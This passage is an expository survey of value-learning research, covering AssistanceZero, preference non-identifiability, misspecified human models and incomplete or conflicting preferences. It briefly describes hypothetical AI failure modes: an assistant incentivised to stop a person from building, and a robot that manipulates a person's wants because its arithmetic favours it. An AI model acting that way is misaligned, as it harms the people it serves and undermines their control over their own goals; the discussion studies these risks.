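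In the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert working alone would do this only if $\theta$ were exactly a half. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects them. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, though, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer effect in a simulated navigation task. A person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. An expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map, while a teacher also visits other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, robots with a teacher did better on all three measures, including how much reward they missed. They missed the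 least when they assumed that the teacher was only moderately rational. A robot learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, many reward functions predict the same best path, so the teacher can't show which one is right.

Finding the best joint plan is difficult because, in general, two players with different information have to reason about each other's entire history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in this game, the robot's current belief about $\theta$ and the state of the world are enough to plan from. This reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker and a hidden variable, which is much easier but still hard. The reduction also assumes the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which they call clearly infeasible in reality. Malik, Palaniappan and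 colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, experiments stayed small for years, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised that number to about $10^{400}$. Its game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid with ten block types (counting air as one). A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant helps her without seeing the blueprint. Both players get +1 for every block placed or broken that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and −1 for every one that takes it further away. The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked, and the assistant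 was tested on houses it had not seen in training. Some useful jobs, such as digging the foundation, require hardly any knowledge of the goal, while decorating requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behaviour directly from reward. It failed because almost every block the assistant places early in training is wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

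AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network with a memory reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- promising next actions for the assistant;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house;
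- a prediction of the person's next action.

A tree search then simulates possible futures. At each step it tries an action for the assistant that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, and samples the person's response from the network's prediction. It calculates the reward as an average over the possible goals. If the network gives a probability of 0.7 that a location should hold wood, placing wood there is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ on average. If the probability is only 0.4, placing wood is worth −0.2, and it is better to do something else until the person's behaviour makes the goal clearer. After each batch of games, training moves the network's suggested actions towards those the search selected, and its predictions towards what happened, including the actual blueprint.

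To train this way, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person, so they recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people build. Two models assumed that people pursue the reward almost optimally. One of these, an approximation of the Boltzmann model, predicted actions very badly, with an average error of 12.2 on a logarithmic scale. Giving all 20,000 or so actions equal probability would score 9.9, if the scale uses natural logarithms. A model that imitated the recorded actions scored 1.9 but built more slowly than real people. The model they chose, piKL, adds some planning to imitation, and it scored 2.0 and built at a realistic pace. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models also performed worst when paired with other models of people.

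This result counts against the likelihood used throughout the field, although it comes from only one task. A score worse than uniform guessing means the model assigned high probability to the wrong actions, so a lower $\beta$ would probably have helped. But people also look around, walk back and forth and build in a habitual order, and no value of $\beta$ produces these patterns.

The results with simulated builders were as follows. "Actions" counts the blocks that the simulated person placed or broke.

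| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
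| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The pretrained assistant was trained like a code-completion tool. It learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and it acts when it is confident. The fine-tuned assistant had the same training first, then learned to copy an expert human helper. AssistanceZero did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training, so its lead doesn't come from extra computation during the game. Without the memory, the assistant was no help at all.

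Sixteen people then each built a house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They did not know which helper was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated helpfulness at 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others like them. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which follows from treating a correction as evidence about the whole house.

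The experiment shows that a system can plan under uncertainty about a vast number of goals and that real people benefit. It is weaker as a comparison with how companies train language models, because the fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a baseline with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the reward, because raters can hardly say whether one step to the left is better than one step up. The task also removes most of what makes human utilities difficult to learn. The builders have a blueprint, and the true goal is always a grid of blocks, which the network can represent. In training, the program can check its guesses against the right answer, but no such answer exists for what people value in life.

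### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models, with messages in place of actions and task descriptions in place of blueprints. One language model plays the user, and another judges whether the assistant completed the task. The judge is given the real task, so fooling the simulated user earns the assistant no reward. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, which training on single replies tends to discourage.

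Work from 2026 follows much of this plan. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which $\Theta$ is a set of user intentions written in ordinary language. The assistant plans with a model of the user that deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests. This is a stricter test than the piKL rows above, where AssistanceZero was tested with the same simulated person as in training. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant on whole conversations with a user who knows requirements that the assistant can't see. The reward is success at the task minus a penalty for long messages and extra turns. This favours assistants that find out what the user needs, but it doesn't require an explicit probability distribution over the user's goals, so an assistant trained this way might ask good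 questions without being able to report how unsure it is.

Both approaches depend on the simulated user, as AssistanceZero did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares prompting a language model to play the user, which is easier, with fine-tuning a model on what real users wrote. Using a larger model as the simulator produced significantly better assistants only when it was fine-tuned. The assistants all started from the same small language model, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. It agrees with the Minecraft study, in which the human models that worked best had learned from recordings of people.

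Another option is not to infer goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program, so that the person soon reaches the important decisions and makes them herself. For each training example, the method selects the longest continuation whose probability under a language model is high enough. The assistant doesn't use an estimate of anyone's utility function, so a bad estimate can't mislead it. But predictable code isn't always what the person wants, because common mistakes are also predictable.

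## What behaviour cannot reveal about utilities

Without a blueprint like AssistanceZero's to check its guesses against, a system that learns utilities from people's behaviour can go wrong in two ways that more data will not fix. The first is non-identifiability, in which many utility functions fit even unlimited data equally well. If the system knows about this ambiguity, it can represent it in its probabilities. The second is misspecification, in which the system has a false model of how people choose. More data can then make it more confident in a wrong answer, and its probabilities will not show that the model is false.

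### One behaviour, three explanations

If a woman drinks tea every morning, we conclude that she likes tea. This assumes something about how her likes lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the woman's behaviour if the planner produces exactly that behaviour when applied to the reward function.

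Here are three compatible pairs:

| Agent | How she chooses | Reward for drinking tea | Reward for drinking coffee | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

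Any behaviour, however complicated, maximises some reward function, such as one that gives a point for whatever a person does in each situation. In fact, any reward function is compatible with that person's behaviour, since we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the same behaviour.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change an agent's choices, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments resolves most of the other ambiguities. But the three agents in the table behave alike in every environment, so observing their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

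Suppose one drink is worth 1 to the woman and the other −1, and the robot has no idea which is which. If it always brings tea, it could lose 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever drink she prefers, and no other policy has a lower worst-case average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the robot does, some reward function it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that a description of what is the case doesn't imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

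### Why simplicity does not settle it

The obvious reply is that nobody is anti-rational. Any set of data fits endless absurd hypotheses, and scientists get by through preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has four steps:

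1. Every compatible pair contains the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. Each pair in the table consists of the behaviour plus a few lines of code. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. The pair we would accept as a true account of the person must also record which of her actions are mistakes, and how large the mistakes are. That makes it longer.
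4. Two minus signs turn any acceptable pair into one with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it again. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer.

A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the program that describes it. If the intended pair is only 20 bits longer than an absurd one, it starts about a million times less probable, and no observation of her behaviour will close the gap.

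All the steps except the third are proofs, provided the programming language can express operations like "take the maximum" briefly. (Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has a very short name, but they would need to know the pair first.) The third step is a conjecture. In support of it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

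The conjecture is plausible, but the fourth step is a serious problem even without it. A system that is evenly split between a utility function and its negative assigns every option a mean utility of zero, so it has no reason to prefer one option over another. Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes the three pairs in the table, but not others built on the same principle.

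### Ambiguities that do no harm

If we take the planner as given, far less is left undetermined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains ambiguous even with unlimited data of various kinds, and when that ambiguity matters. If the data can't distinguish two reward functions but both lead to the same result in a given use, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

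One harmless change, potential shaping, pays a person in advance for reaching a state and takes the payment back later. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take the earlier example of the study and the kitchen, with $\gamma=0.9$, and set $\Phi$ to 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the study. Walking into the kitchen then earns an extra 9, and each further step there costs 1. After discounting, those later costs add up to exactly 9, so someone who goes to the kitchen and stays gains nothing overall.

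Another change, redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a bus is late half the time. If a punctual ride is worth 8 and a late one 0, the average is 4, the same as if both were worth 4. A person who maximises expected reward makes the same choices in both cases.

The table lists what each kind of data leaves open. "Runs" are stretches of behaviour.

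| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough to act optimally in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann behaviour with a known $\beta$ | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of runs of any length | Only rewards for impossible events | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Some shaping, and rewards for events that never come up | Yes |
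| Choices between gambles over complete runs | The same, plus the scale of the rewards | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of runs of any length | At least the scale and, in some environments, much more | Not always |

Comparisons that contain errors reveal more about utilities than perfect ones. Suppose a person always ranks A above B and B above C. Their utilities could be 10, 6 and 0, or 10, 4 and 0. An even gamble between A and C is worth 5, which is less than B in the first case and more in the second, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the gamble is better than B. If the person makes Boltzmann errors with $\beta=1$, they pick B over C 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 98.2 per cent in the second, and enough data will show the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the errors following that exact formula. If the errors follow a different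 formula, the utilities inferred from their frequency will be wrong.

Harmless ambiguities can become harmful when the environment changes. If the woman moves to a city where the bus is always on time, a ride is worth 8 under one of the two reward functions and 4 under the other. If walking is worth 5, she should take the bus under the first and walk under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result, that when an action has different consequences in the new environment, the average reward the system has learned for it there could be anything. The theorem assumes that rewards depend on how an action turns out, and not just on the action.

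Data from several environments help with this problem. In a third city, the bus is on time nine times out of ten, and the woman's choices imply that a ride there is worth 7.2. Only values of 8 for a punctual ride and 0 for a late one fit both this figure and the average of 4 in the first city. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other doesn't. But within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, so observing a person in a new environment may be more useful than asking her a new kind of question in the same one.

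### When the model of the person is wrong

These results assume that people choose in the way the system thinks they do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines what happens when they don't. In the paper's setup, the system assumes one rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, the person follows another, and the system sees unlimited data. The paper applies two tests to the learned reward function. The easier test is whether it makes the same behaviour optimal as the true reward function does, and the harder is whether it ranks all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

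| The system assumes | It still finds the optimal behaviour if | It still ranks all behaviour correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Nothing about the assumption is wrong | Never, even if the assumption is right |
| The Boltzmann model | In every situation, the person takes the best actions most often and the others at least sometimes | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

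(In the maximum causal entropy model, a person seeks reward while keeping her behaviour as random as possible.)

Under the condition in the middle row, a system that uses the Boltzmann model can find out what is best for people even if the model's predictions about how often they make each mistake are badly wrong. But that condition fails when errors are systematic. Someone who puts off a tax return on most evenings, although she would be better off doing it, takes the best action least often.

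None of the three models passes either test if the system assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong consequences of the person's actions. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

For example, a woman chooses every morning between a coffee next door that is worth 1 to her, a better coffee three time steps away that is worth 4, and staying at home, which is worth 0. She is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, so the better coffee counts for only $4\times0.5^3=0.5$ when she decides. The robot knows that she follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, but wrongly assumes that her discount factor is 0.9. It correctly learns from her choices that the better coffee counts for 0.5 when she decides, but then divides by $0.9^3$ and concludes that the coffee is worth 0.69. If it can bring her either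 coffee without a wait, it therefore brings the one from next door.

More mornings make the robot surer of this. The table counts mornings on which she chose between the better café and staying at home:

| Mornings | Estimated value of the better coffee | Standard error | Distance from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 12 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 117 standard errors |
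| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.003 | 1,170 standard errors |

The robot's statistics are correct, but a posterior divides probability only among the hypotheses it includes, and this robot's designers included only those with a discount factor of 0.9. The posterior can therefore become arbitrarily narrow without including the truth. The robot also sees no point in asking her which coffee she prefers. It would not notice anything odd about the data either. A record of 60 teas and 57 coffees would be very improbable under a model in which she strongly prefers tea, but here the false model predicts her choices exactly as well as the true one.

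### How much error is too much?

The 2022 theorems require the learned reward function to pass the test exactly. Skalse and Abate left open whether a nearly correct model of people leads to a nearly correct reward function. The answer matters a great deal because nobody will ever have a perfect model.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a theorem for settings in which actions vary continuously, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very far from the inferred one. In their example, the person follows the Boltzmann model unless her reward parameter is extremely low, in which case she is vastly more likely to choose from a tiny range of actions. The only observed action falls in that range.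 Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, because she deviates from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be observed.

The good news requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes her more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this assumption,

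$$E\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the average squared error in the inferred reward parameters. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the human model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$. The constant $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on rewards. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a smaller upper limit on the error in the inferred reward.

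The limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on the model's error when only the discount factor is wrong. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and an assumed discount factor of 0.9, this limit is roughly 1,000 times the difference between the assumed and true factors. But even a model that expects people to choose completely at random among five actions has an error of at most 1.6 on this measure. The formula gives a tighter limit than that only if the two discount factors differ by less than about 0.0016.

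The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the formula, because in each case small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk past dangerous lava to a distant goal or settle for a nearer reward of 1, and the system had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues made the person shortsighted, or overconfident about reaching the goal, and increased the bias step by step. In a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misjudged the engine and people who were still learning, and the system had to infer the landing pad's location.

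Hong and colleagues also recorded ten real people playing the landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then changed the system's model of the player in stages from a near-perfect player to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the model approached the imitation. This was an easy test, though, because there was only one number to infer and each stage brought the model closer to the players in every respect at once. Real improvements in psychology may correct one bias and leave another that used to cancel it out.

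Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object to how Hong and colleagues measure those errors. A reward of 0.01 for tea and −0.01 for coffee is numerically very close to the reverse, but the two lead to opposite choices. Doubling large rewards changes the numbers a lot but leaves the best choice the same. Skalse and Abate's own measure runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds.

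The two results are compatible, because one describes what can happen and the other describes what did happen in some fairly simple tasks. The woman with the two cafés illustrates both. If her true discount factor is 0.85 and the robot assumes 0.9, it estimates the value of the better coffee at 3.37 instead of 4, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the reward worth 4 is thirty steps away, the same small error compounds, and the robot estimates its value at 0.72. Mistakes about patience therefore do the most harm to people's long-term goals, where everyday choices also give the fewest chances to notice them.

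### Learning people's biases

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems that were given the correct model of a simulated person's bias with systems that always used the Boltzmann model. Some biases made the reward harder to infer and some made it easier, but the loss from using the wrong model was much greater than these differences. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead and walked to a poor reward because she couldn't see a better one further away. The Boltzmann system inferred that the poor reward was nearly as good as the better one.

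Learning people's biases from data instead of guessing them would be useful. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this by training a neural network to act as the planner. Their simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were six types, including a perfectly rational one, a shortsighted one, one that gave in to temptations it hadn't foreseen and one that underestimated risks. Each type also had a version with random Boltzmann errors, making twelve in all.

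Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that data alone can't separate planner from reward, so Shah and colleagues tried two methods that each add an assumption. In the first method, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. It learned the planner from these and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the second, they gave it no rewards but assumed that people are close to rational. They first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the data.

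The scores below give the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The first two columns are averages calculated from Shah and colleagues' results for each type.

| Method | Six types without random errors | Six types with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes people are optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
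| Network that assumes the Boltzmann model | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Planner learned from a rational starting point | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| The same without the rational starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. Shah and colleagues still thought the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because an exact planner scored 98.1 with a perfectly rational person. Their figures support this only for people who make no random errors. The exact planner did badly with people who make them, as real people do.

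The row with 2.6 per cent illustrates the theorem. Without the assumption that people are roughly rational, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet this version predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfectly rational agent's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from the assumption of rationality. Developers therefore can't check a learned utility function by testing how well it predicts what people do, although this is the easiest test to run.

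### Where the missing assumptions could come from

The most modest remedy is to collect several kinds of feedback. This reduces the ambiguities in Skalse and colleagues' table, but it can't distinguish the rational tea drinker from the anti-rational one, because talking is also behaviour. An anti-rational agent who wants coffee would say she wants tea. To learn from what people say, the system has to assume that they usually mean it.

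Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These assumptions concern which rewards are more likely and what counts as approximately rational, and observation alone can't establish either. People evidently share many of them, since they constantly judge that others are acting against their own interests and often agree in these judgments. In 2019 Armstrong made this the basis of a research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. It starts from what goes on in people's heads. When someone imagines two situations and judges one better, Armstrong counts this as a partial preference. The agenda would combine many partial preferences into one utility function, settling conflicts partly by what the person wants her own preferences to be.

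An example from the 2017 paper shows why it might help to examine how an agent reaches its decisions. Alice holds a very strong poker hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win. She stays in. She may want his money and have calculated the odds, or she may want to lose in order to flatter him, and his confident manner has convinced her that he holds those cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both explain her choice. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided one knew what the variables stood for. Nobody can yet read a human brain in such detail. Armstrong's agenda also needs rules for weighing one partial preference against another, and those rules are further normative assumptions.

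A discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* considers a simpler assumption, that people may be wrong in anything they do but not in what they say about how they want their lives to go. One participant thinks this assumption is better than most models of human error but could still be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they value.

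The assumption with the most experimental support is that we know what people wanted in some tasks. Shah and colleagues got their best average score with it, and Laidlaw and colleagues relied on it in 2025 for their models of builders. The 2026 comparison of simulated users is weaker support, because it measured how good the resulting assistants were, not whether the users' utilities had been recovered. Going beyond such tasks is difficult, because someone's habits when she builds a house may be a poor guide to the mistakes she makes in choosing a career, and we have no equivalent of a blueprint to show what she wanted from a career.

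Designers can also give the system more hypotheses. Suppose the café robot considers discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely. Its data fit both equally well, so it remains evenly split on whether the better coffee is worth 4 or 0.69. The mean is 2.34, so it brings the better coffee, but it now has a reason to ask. It can also learn when circumstances change. If the better café moves to one step away, the woman should choose it over staying at home 88 per cent of the time under the true hypothesis and 65 per cent under the other. After about thirty such mornings, the robot would typically consider the true hypothesis more than 60 times as likely as the other.

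This works because, under both hypotheses, she discounts at a constant rate and otherwise follows the same rule. If the designers keep adding hypotheses, they eventually reach the anti-rational agent, which fits everything she will ever do. They have to stop somewhere, and their choice of where to stop is also a normative assumption.

Some hypotheses are also dangerous to include when a robot can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a robot that gives a small probability to the hypothesis that whatever a person wants after the robot has manipulated her is what she really wants. Suppose this probability is 1 per cent and ordinary help is worth 10 whether or not the hypothesis is true. The robot could instead make her want something very easy to provide, which would be worth 5 by her present utilities but 1,000 if her new wants count. On average, manipulation is then worth $0.99\times5+0.01\times1000=14.95$,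 so the robot manipulates her. If its designers had left the hypothesis out, it would have helped her in the ordinary way.

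## People whose preferences are incomplete, conflicting or changing

The robot in the café example made a bad mistake, but there was a right answer, because the better coffee was worth 4 to the woman. The off-switch game and the assistance game also assume that one utility function is correct and that the machine just doesn't know which. This assumption may fail for a person who can't rank two options, for a group of people who disagree, and for someone whose wants depend on what the machine has done to her.

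### Neither better nor equally good

Suppose a woman can work as a lawyer or as a teacher. She cares about her career and her family, and she has no fixed rate for trading one for the other.

| Job | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 8 | 4 |
| Lawyer at a slightly worse firm | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Teacher | 5 | 7 |
| Teacher with slightly better prospects | 5.1 | 7 |

A person's preferences are incomplete when they neither rank two options nor treat them as equally good. For example, someone choosing between a job in law and a job in teaching may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to the teaching job would make her prefer it. Yet when the teaching job is slightly improved, she is as torn as before.

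Someone who doesn't know which job would suit her can also remain unsure after a small improvement, but information would help her. A trial month in a school is useful to a woman who doesn't know whether she would enjoy teaching, but not to one who already knows exactly what both jobs would be like. In practice the two cases are hard to tell apart, because nobody can rule out that more reflection would settle the matter.

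Benavoli and colleagues also distinguish incompleteness from limited discernment. A person with a single utility function may not notice differences below some threshold, so she cannot choose between two similar options, and a small improvement to one of them may not help. But she loses little by choosing wrongly, at most the size of the threshold, whereas the woman above gives up three units of career or three of family whatever she does.

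A common objection is that people with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose the woman has the better teaching job. She has no objection to swapping it for law, or to then swapping law for the ordinary teaching job, so she can end up with a worse job than she started with. She can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, though she then has to remember her past choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, deny that rational agents have to maximise expected utility and suggest building AI systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any utility function.

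### What forced choices do to the learner

The people who compare answers for a reward model usually have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues work out what a machine learns when some of the options are incomparable. They assume that a person forced to choose puts a weight $w$ on her first utility and $1-w$ on her second, and that the weight varies a little from one occasion to the next. If its average is $t$ and its standard deviation is roughly $\tau$, she picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

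$$P(x\succ y)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1+(1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the advantages of $x$ over $y$ on the two utilities, and $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

Suppose the weight the woman gives her career averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Law then has an average advantage of 0.3 over teaching, and she picks it 69 per cent of the time. The better law firm also has an advantage of 0.3 over the worse one, but she picks it every time because it is better on both counts. A reward model that assumes one level of noise for all comparisons can't fit both figures, and will treat her as someone who makes mistakes even though she has made none.

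A machine with only a single best estimate of a person's preferences never defers to that person if they seem to make mistakes, which matters for supervision. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of collecting preference data is flawed from the start.

Their remedy is to let people answer "I can't choose" and to learn a vector of utilities instead of one. If the woman picks one job, the machine infers that this job is better on both utilities. If she can't choose, it infers a trade-off. They tested this in simulation, using 100 choices among 60 options, and recovered both hidden utilities except for how each scale was stretched. So the machine can learn that career and family conflict, but not how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. The test was easy because the program was given the correct number of utilities and because the options differed along a single dimension.

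When a person's preferences are represented by a vector of utilities, no alternative is better than deferring to a rational person on every utility, whether or not the machine is uncertain. Deferring is not necessarily the best option, though, and when the options are incomparable, the machine in this model remains undecided and does nothing. Benavoli and colleagues expect the machine to defer more often in practice because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they didn't test this. If the person makes mistakes and the machine is certain of her utilities, deferring is still the worse choice.

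### When the principles themselves conflict

Someone might hope that careful thought would fill the gaps in people's preferences. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some questions it can't, because principles that most people accept contradict one another. His examples come from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. The first three connect these worlds, with made-up welfare levels:

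| World | Who lives in it | Why it is at least as good as the world before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at welfare 100 | – |
| 2 | 1,000 people at 101 and a huge number at 1 | The first 1,000 gain, and the extra lives are worth living |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all at 2 | Nearly everybody gains, and welfare is equal |
| 4 | As many people as in world 3, all at 3 | Everybody gains, so it is strictly better |

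The fourth principle is that some very happy population, say world 1, is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living, such as world 4. This makes the comparisons circular. A utility function can't rank the four worlds in a circle, so it must violate at least one principle.

Eckersley finds that learning the utility function from people instead of writing it down doesn't help, because the people giving feedback hold the conflicting principles, and a network that outputs one number per outcome must still violate one of them. He thinks the problem already exists on a small scale in tools that help hospitals allocate treatment, which trade length of life against quality of life. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he considers it irresponsible to build one into a machine while there is so little agreement on which to accept.

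He proposes making the objective uncertain in one of two ways. The first is to use a partial order, which leaves some comparisons open. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open. If only the comparison between worlds 1 and 4 were left open, the other three would still imply that world 4 is better than world 1, which would settle the comparison.

The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the $n$ comparisons in a circle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least $1/n$. With four principles, at least one has a 25 per cent or higher chance of being violated.

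These are minimums for a system meant to respect every principle, and they don't determine how it should act. If each ranking comes with utilities and the system maximises their average, it again has a single complete ranking and is certain to violate some principle. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as taking the action most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. Suppose the system spreads its doubt evenly, giving each of the four comparisons a probability of 75 per cent. When it chooses among all four worlds, each is equally likely to be best, so it asks for supervision. But when it compares them two at a time, one leads by 75 to 25. Unless the required margin is at least 50 points, the system will move from world 1 to 2, to 3, to 4 and back to 1.

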